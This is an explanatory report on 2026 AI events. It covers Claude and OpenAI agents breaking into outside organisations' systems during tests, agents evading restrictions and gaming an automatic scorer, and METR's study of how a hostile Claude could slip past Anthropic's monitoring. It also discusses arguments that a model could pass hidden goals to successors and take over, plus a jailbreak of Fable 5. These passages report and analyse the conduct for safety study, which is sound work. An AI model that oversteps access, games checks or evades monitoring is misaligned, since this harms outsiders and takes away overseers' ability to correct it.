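On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside partner.

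There was one incident for every 47,000 test runs, but even a rate this low will produce some break-ins when companies run tests on this scale. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its own records and published the result.

### Were these just failed tests?

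The newsletter AI Central blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's engineering. It quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, OpenAI ran powerful agents without their usual safeguards in a badly isolated environment, and the solution is better isolation. AI Central is sceptical of the regulation that companies and politicians proposed after the break-in, and suspects the largest companies of using the incident to promote rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

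OpenAI's account partly supports this reading. The company stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of its commercial products, and believes those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis of the attack on it, gave a similar account. Fortune quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

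METR's argument requires only that a model can harm outsiders before release, and OpenAI's prototype did. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the attack didn't depend on anyone outside OpenAI having access to the prototype. The sceptics are right that better engineering might have prevented the break-in, but METR's argument holds even if the model wasn't malicious and the company was badly run.

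Companies cannot simply stop testing models with safeguards switched off. OpenAI uses these tests to find out what a model can do and which protections it needs before release. A law requiring tests for dangerous skills before release would probably lead to more tests of this kind, and it could increase the danger to outsiders unless it also set rules for running them safely.

The sceptics' description also doesn't cover some of the misbehaviour. The agents first tried to get around restrictions in May, while training on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. The model that posted to GitHub got past a barrier that was switched on. In early July, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, but agents found another within days. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become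 more capable.

### How close did this come to catastrophe?

The damage in July was limited. Hugging Face lost private code and had to replace stolen credentials, while OpenAI reported that its own customers' data was not affected. A catastrophe would require agents that could do far greater harm, or keep operating while people tried to stop them.

Before the break-in, METR had examined part of this question in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR studied the models' abilities and behaviour, and how the companies monitored them. It also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out how a hostile version of Claude could act without getting caught.

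METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without humans knowing. 80,000 Hours makes the stronger claim that the models have the means, motive and opportunity.

An agent might misbehave to finish its work rather than to gain power. Models often cheated on METR's hardest tasks, and an agent that was running out of computing power might take more. Agents had the opportunity to misbehave because staff often let them act with an employee's permissions without asking first, and because monitoring had gaps. Rein found several ways to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, one of which Anthropic fixed within a day of his discovering it.

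The agents were much worse at staying hidden. Their attempts to disguise suspicious commands made the commands more conspicuous, and their explanations made no sense. When METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 16 good and 16 bad strategies for evading the company's monitoring, the models could barely tell the good from the bad. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile Claude within days, or weeks at most, and could undo most of what it had done.

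These findings describe the models and companies that METR studied in February and March 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October. In July, the Hugging Face attack showed that large numbers of agents could cooperate, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments to the others. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The attack alone can't confirm that prediction about future models.

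The attack raises a doubt about METR's more reassuring finding, because clumsy agents are less dangerous only if somebody notices their mistakes and reacts. OpenAI's agents sent thousands of messages, set off alerts and crashed a piece of the company's software, but the company let its tests continue. It did not start the investigation that led to Hugging Face until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

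## What changes when unreleased AI speeds up AI research?

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 lasted three days. The effects of automating AI research can last much longer, because they carry over into the next model. If an unreleased model helps its developer build a better one, that model can help even more with the one after it, while the public is still using an older product.

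### How the feedback loop works

The loop starts when a company gives a new model to its own researchers. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, which helps the researchers find better training methods sooner than they would alone. They use these methods to train a more capable successor. It can do tasks that the first model did badly, so the researchers find the next improvements sooner still.

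A company can use AI to speed up its research without releasing the AI to customers. Customers help by paying for chips and finding faults that the company's own tests missed, but even without them, the company can repeat the cycle of using one model to help build the next several times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

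The complete loop no longer needs human researchers either. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company said it had not reached this point and might never do so.

Progress can speed up long before AI can do all of the research. If a model does half of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the research takes about half as long. In May 2026, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for overlooking this possibility.

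### Why a test at release may come too late

*Beware delaying public deployment* applies the loop to the worst outcome, in which an AI system takes control of the world, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a few people. In the post's simplified account, a company first uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model builds a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it can and wants to. If it doesn't take over, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

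The post argues that a strict test at release would probably come too late to prevent the disaster in this account, even though the disaster follows a release. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research, so people need to intervene before they hand the research over to that model.

The post's example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, which does not share its makers' goals. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. In 2030, one of its descendants kills off humanity. A safety test in 2030 would be too late, because humans lost control when Agent-4 took over the research. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence that events would go this way.

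The argument needs four premises:

1. A company will let an unreleased model do all or nearly all of its AI research.
2. The model doing the research largely determines the goals of its successor.
3. That model may have goals its developers did not intend, and they may fail to notice.
4. Once the dangerous successor exists, people are unlikely to keep it from being released or escaping.

No company has yet reached the degree of automation that the argument assumes. Staff at Anthropic told METR in 2026 that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is therefore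 a warning about later models, which companies want to build. OpenAI, for example, hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

It is less certain that a model would pass on its goals. A model that writes the training code and produces the training data has many chances to influence its successor. But AI developers struggle to give models the goals they want, and a model trying to pass on its own goals would face the same technical problem. People would also still choose some training objectives and could compare the new model with older ones. The post concedes in a footnote that it matters how "sticky" goals are, meaning how well they survive from one generation to the next. Its author thinks misaligned goals, those that developers did not intend, are probably stickier than good ones, but gives no evidence.

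The incidents of 2026 offer some support for the idea that developers might miss bad goals. OpenAI's tests missed the tendency that led its model to post results on GitHub. However, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is very different from secretly shaping a successor. According to the post, internal use can help developers find such problems, but it would be better to find them in less sensitive work than AI research.

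The post gives several reasons why people would fail to keep a dangerous successor off the market. The model might pretend to be safe, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political fight over its release. Companies or countries in a race might release it because it was so useful. Even if none of this happened, it might escape, or a thief might steal and release its weights.

Most of these dangers require a model far more capable than those of 2026. Competitive pressure already exists, but it didn't stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos from general release for months. The post also acknowledges that a model would need more ability to take over from inside a company than after a public release. A release gate would therefore deny a moderately capable model the easier path to takeover. One reader replied that internally deployed models still posed the greater risk.

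If the premises hold, the most important check is the one made before a model starts doing research, because people may no longer be able to correct the system by the time of a later check. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its author calls this view tentative and says it could easily change. Release tests can still stop a dangerous model whose goals came from ordinary training mistakes, provided the model cannot deceive its testers.

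When a company releases a model, its rivals can use it to automate their research or train their own models on its outputs. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, because it would bring powerful AI sooner and shrink the leader's advantage. A release gate could therefore slow the loop at rival companies without slowing it at the company that built the model. The post's guess is that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, and it notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block customers from using its models for frontier AI research. If such blocks worked, the public could have a model without every rival getting an automated researcher.

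### Power gained in private

A company might use automated AI research to gain power even if its models did exactly what they were told. Apollo's primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a company that automates its research, keeps its best models to itself, and pulls ahead of everyone else without their knowing. Outsiders have so far judged the pace of AI progress partly from inputs they can see, such as computing power, but automated research could make progress much faster without a matching change in those inputs. A few people might then gain great economic power that nobody could check, and in the extreme case they could use it to undermine democratic government.

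*Beware delaying public deployment* describes a related danger, in which the AI that takes over serves one person or a small group. It argues that public release makes this less likely by putting the best models into many hands. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The public uses a model that is months behind, and not knowing about the faster progress is part of why it fails to act.

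Outsiders have already missed one period of rapid private progress. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An official who tracked only Anthropic's computing power would have seen nothing unusual. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from a jump with Mythos, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models.

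A company that speeds up its research is still far from having unchecked power. If it progresses twice as fast as its rivals, after six months it will be about six months further ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. If its rivals speed up by the same factor, the companies' order doesn't change. METR studied only Anthropic, so it did not establish whether Anthropic was progressing faster than OpenAI or Google.

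The company would also have to turn its better models into money or influence, which is hard to do in secret. Selling access to a model reveals what it can do. The company could instead sell products its models had designed, or trade on financial markets, which might hide the source of its advantage for longer. Apollo's scenario seems most plausible if the company gains a very large lead quickly, because a smaller lead would give competitors and governments time to notice its effects. Whether it gains such a lead depends largely on how much its models speed up research and whether each improvement speeds up the next.

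### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contains the best available evidence. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, and internal estimates of how much AI was helping. METR accepted no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

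A large acceleration would have been surprising, because AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A company would need much more of something else, such as research labour, to double its pace of progress while its computing power grew at the usual rate.

METR used Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP quotes METR's explanation that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

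The estimate depends on which models METR counts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published in its Haiku 5.5 system card because METR added newer, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

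METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff held this view, though they disagreed among themselves.

The judgment covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. AI developers find it easier to train models on such tasks, so the index may overstate progress on messier work, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking. It would also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, so it could also understate progress.

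METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have Anthropic progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before, with other causes adding about 0.2 times the old rate. METR stressed that its estimate was very uncertain, and it thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

Measuring the acceleration is much easier than identifying its cause. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute, and what employees told it was consistent with AI doubling the pace, but neither finding excludes an ordinary research breakthrough. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, since 2023, on three of four measures. The cause seemed to be a breakthrough of this kind, the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before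 answering. These models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

The arrival of reasoning models is unlikely to explain all of METR's result, because METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and includes the first of these models. But another new method could have had a similar effect. METR couldn't publish all the evidence it saw on this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

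Revenue is another possible but ambiguous sign of acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth came from gaining market share. Todd wanted to see whether the growth would continue once Anthropic earned most of the industry's revenue and had fewer customers left to win from its rivals.

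METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A reader who relied on that report would have underestimated the pace, even though Anthropic discloses more about its research than most companies have to.

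### Why 12-fold productivity does not mean 12-fold progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so most of the reported productivity gain did not lead to faster progress.

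Part of the explanation is that research has bottlenecks. If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest takes as long as ever and limits the total. Let $f$ be the share of the original working time that AI makes 12 times faster. The total speed-up is then

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/12}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work 12 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 6.7 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 26.7 days, a total speed-up of 3.75. For a total speed-up of 1.9, the share of the work that AI speeds up, $f$, has to be about 0.52.

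| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI makes it 12 times faster | Total speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

This is an illustration, and METR did not estimate $f$. It treats research as a sequence of separate tasks, but researchers can do other things while an experiment runs. They also change what they work on, and may try many ideas that take little effort to test and that they would never have attempted without AI.

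Still, the table shows that further acceleration would depend more on the tasks people do themselves, such as choosing experiments and checking results, than on how quickly a model writes code. If AI speeds up only 52% of the work, replacing a 12-fold gain with an infinite one barely changes the overall speedup, but extending the 12-fold gain to 80% of the work nearly doubles it. A model reliable enough to need little checking could speed up research a great deal even if it wrote code no faster than the last one.

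The staff estimates are also poor evidence. METR called them very weak because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. There was a similar dispute over an earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood wanted Anthropic to say how much faster it thought its employees worked, or to stop publishing the survey if the company didn't think the results meant much.

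Employees may sincerely misjudge how much AI helps them. METR ran trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. When METR updated the results in February 2026, developers who had returned for a later trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR had already found such reports unreliable. However, many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were no longer in the trial, so the true benefit may have been much larger.

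AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trials.

The amount of code a company produces is a more objective measure, but it has to be converted into an estimate of research output. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold increase would mean for research output. In every model he tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled if the new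 code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His result also concerns the output of individual researchers, who still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

These measures are all consistent with AI speeding up Anthropic's research, but none supports a 12-fold increase in the pace of progress. The benchmark results deserve the most weight because they measure the models the research produced.

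### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that doesn't mean the pace will double again. The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Suppose each new model makes research $s$ times faster, while the next equally large improvement takes $h$ times as much work. If one generation takes $T_n$ months, the next takes

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{h}{s}$$

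When $s$ is larger than $h$, each generation takes less time than the last. As an invented example, if $s$ is 1.5 and $h$ is 1.3, successive generations take 12, 10.4 and 9 months. If the two values are swapped, they take 12, 13.8 and 16 months, so progress slows down despite the help from AI. Without that help, they would take 12, 18 and 27 months. A loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself and still bring powerful models years earlier.

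The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors are among those who argue that the loops are too weak to sustain themselves. METR's study found that Anthropic's research was faster than before, but this doesn't refute them, because it could be true whether $s$ is larger or smaller than $h$. To tell which is larger, researchers would need to follow several generations of models and see whether the pace of research keeps rising after allowing for growth in computing power and staff.

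Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a more direct objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He argued that if AI were already driving a runaway acceleration, the rate of progress should be rising, and that it was not. METR's results weaken this objection for Anthropic, since the company's unreleased models show a rise that is mostly not visible in its public ones. But Naam's test is still a good one, because a single increase to a new, steady rate would be very different from an explosion, and one year of data can't easily distinguish the two.

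That same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper in which they took the danger of runaway acceleration seriously. Their view carries some weight because the group includes both prominent academic scientists and people who can see what happens inside the leading companies. But it can't settle the dispute, because the doubters question how strong the loop is, and that has to be measured.

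METR considered whether a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments might stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. This supports those who expect further acceleration. However, METR said it was not confident in its assessment and might have missed something important. Its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

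Several people who follow the field expect the feedback loop between AI and AI research to strengthen soon. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of the year. Both forecasts assume that recent trends will continue through the hardest parts of the work, where the bottleneck calculation gives the most reason to doubt that they will.

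Forecasters have also recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. When informed researchers underestimate what is already happening inside a company, the public has little chance of judging it from released products.

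In his reply to METR on 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to know exactly by how much.

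## What happened when powerful models were held back from release in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, five powerful models reached the public late, in a restricted form or not at all. Anthropic and OpenAI made some of these decisions themselves, and the American government was responsible for the others.

| Model | Who held it back, and how | In use inside the company | Early access | Public access |
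|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by choice | From 24 February | About 50 partners from April, about 150 more announced on 2 June | None by late June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by an export-control letter | By 9 June | Selected partners got a sister version, Mythos 5, on 9 June | 9 to 12 June, then again from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | By 26 June | Selected customers from 26 June | About two weeks later |
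| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own safety framework | By 7 August | Selected organisations from 3 September | Planned for the following days, without advanced cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its own tests | By late September | Unknown | Planned for October, shelved in September |

"By" marks the latest date on which internal use can have begun. Only for Mythos Preview is the actual starting date known.

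### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, to make sure it would not damage internal systems, before giving staff wide access. The model passed this review, the company's first of its kind, and employees began using an early version on 24 February.

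Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this, and Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The company based the decision on its own view of what attackers might do with the model.

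Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google (which builds rival models), and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic charged for access but offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

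Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is the best evidence that holding the model back achieved something, but the figure is Anthropic's own and counts flaws found, not flaws repaired. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. It was also inviting about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to join the project. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, so the defenders' head start was temporary.

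Some outsiders accepted the decision at once, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But outsiders could not easily predict how long the restriction would last. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general access to abilities like those of Claude Mythos, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5, with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model.

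How long the public waited for Mythos Preview depends on whether the release of Fable 5 counts as the end of the wait. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June, puts the wait at four months "and counting", because Mythos Preview itself was still unavailable. Measured from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use to the release of Fable 5, the wait was 105 days. Fable 5 gave the public the general abilities of a newer model, such as writing software, but blocked its most dangerous cyber functions. The 105-day figure is therefore better for judging what ordinary users missed, though the wait had not ended for security researchers outside Project Glasswing.

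### Executive Order 14409

Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concern about Mythos also prompted the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to prepare two things.

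One arrangement was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask officials whether a model it is still developing is covered, give them access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

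The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places those 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although many news reports, including Free Malaysia Today's, place them before public release. A company that followed the whole framework would therefore give the model first to the government, then to selected partners and finally to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

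The security case for the order is that defenders need a head start. If a model that can find and exploit existing flaws in a bank's software goes on sale to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start looking on the same day, and defenders still have to write, test and install a repair. Early access lets defenders make some of the repairs before the model goes on sale. The order also sets up a clearing house where government and industry can coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, presents protecting infrastructure and keeping America's lead in AI as parts of the same policy. Glasswing's results support the idea that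 early access helps defenders find flaws, though they don't show that 30 days is enough time to fix them.

The NSA's threshold concerns only cyber skills, so a model's ability to automate AI research doesn't count towards it. Developers may consult officials during training but don't have to.

The order also gives officials no new power to delay a release. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or clearance. TechTarget (2026) doubted whether participation would be voluntary in practice, particularly for companies that had or wanted government contracts.

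### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration stopped a release by other means. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers that day.

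In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It believed the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over findings this minor would stop nearly all new releases by frontier companies.

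Anthropic gave more details on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit in its first statement. When the company repeated the test, every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests for ordinary programming help more often than before.

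If Anthropic's tests are right, other products already on the market posed the same danger that prompted the order. Almost all the public evidence, however, comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger. It reports that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access the next day, which is why accounts of the episode disagree about its length. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days, which is how long the controls lasted, but the public went without the model for 19 days.

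The order's legal basis is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written shortly after the order, points out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or the law it relied on. According to the analysis, the most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but had never sent one this broad.

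The wording used to lift the restrictions fits that explanation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. The change also covered "deemed" exports, which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not explain what had changed. If Just Security is right, the government used a power meant to prevent weapons proliferation to take a chatbot away from hundreds of millions of people.

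Anthropic already wanted the government to have power over releases, but through a statute and a transparent process based on technical facts. It also had commercial reasons to settle. Fortune (2026) notes that the company, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors might worry that the government could switch off its products at will. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic made these commitments freely or in exchange for getting Fable 5 back.

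### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI avoided a recall by consulting the government before release. It showed officials its plans and what its new GPT-5.6 models could do, and they asked it to start with a limited release. On 26 June it offered the models to a few trusted partners and promised general access within weeks.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report, citing the company, that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The Next Web (2026), relying on Bloomberg, says officials approved access customer by customer, and calls this the first American frontier model released under a government-managed access list. All three accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have submitted names and waited for approval. The difference matters for accountability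 because a rejected customer should complain to OpenAI if the company drew up the list, but if officials did, there was no published rule they had to follow.

No law or formal order required OpenAI to restrict the release, but the request came two weeks after the government had shown, with Fable 5, what it could do to a company whose release worried it. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

### Ball and De Mooy on the missing standard

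By late June, officials had withdrawn one company's model and restricted another's, although the order they had just issued was voluntary. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote that the views were not the company's, argued that this amounted to compulsory licensing. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for a licence, so any company that asked to release a model as capable as Mythos would be refused until the government had a standard. Ball doubted that a good standard would arrive soon, because few of the officials involved had worked on frontier AI.

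His prediction was too pessimistic. The government let Fable 5 return on 1 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale shortly afterwards, before the framework was due. But these releases don't resolve his complaint, because the companies got their approvals through private negotiation and the next company to ask would have no published standard to follow.

Ball also thought the delays were expensive. A frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Fable 5 was offline for about a sixth of it (19 days). Anthropic could not make up the lost sales later unless its rivals were delayed too. Ball also worried that only a few powerful organisations, including the government, would have the best AI.

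Ball did not fault the government for worrying about security, and neither does the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, she accepts that officials may reasonably review a model with advanced cyber skills before its release, but objects that they were using their discretion instead of following a set process. She asks how a developer would know that its model was covered, how long a review could last, who could get early access, how a company could appeal, and what the public would learn. In early August she counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access and found no published criteria for choosing them.

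De Mooy argues that the government can publish its thresholds while keeping its tests classified. This is her reply to the obvious defence of secrecy, that detailed tests would show attackers what a model can do and help developers train models to pass them. The government took this approach to encryption for decades, and exporters knew what key length would bring a product under control. A similar threshold for AI would be harder to write, since a model's skill at hacking has no natural unit like key length. But her other proposals don't need such a unit. She wants a fixed deadline after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law, written reasons for each decision, and yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed and what they decided.

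The framework was due on 1 August. On 5 August, De Mooy wrote that the White House intended to keep it secret. The order stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it, but a secret framework makes it difficult to tell whether the order is working. Outsiders can know whether the NSA has designated any models, how long it has spent on each one, or whether a company has refused to take part only if officials or companies say so.

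### OpenAI's two Astra models

The publicly known restrictions on GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

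Two days later OpenAI began the release anyway, starting with selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber functions. Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, selling a restricted version of a model while trusted partners used a less restricted one. This approach gives the public most of a model's benefits before it is safe in every respect. But it depends on safeguards that hold against determined users, and the Amazon report showed that even strong safeguards can have gaps.

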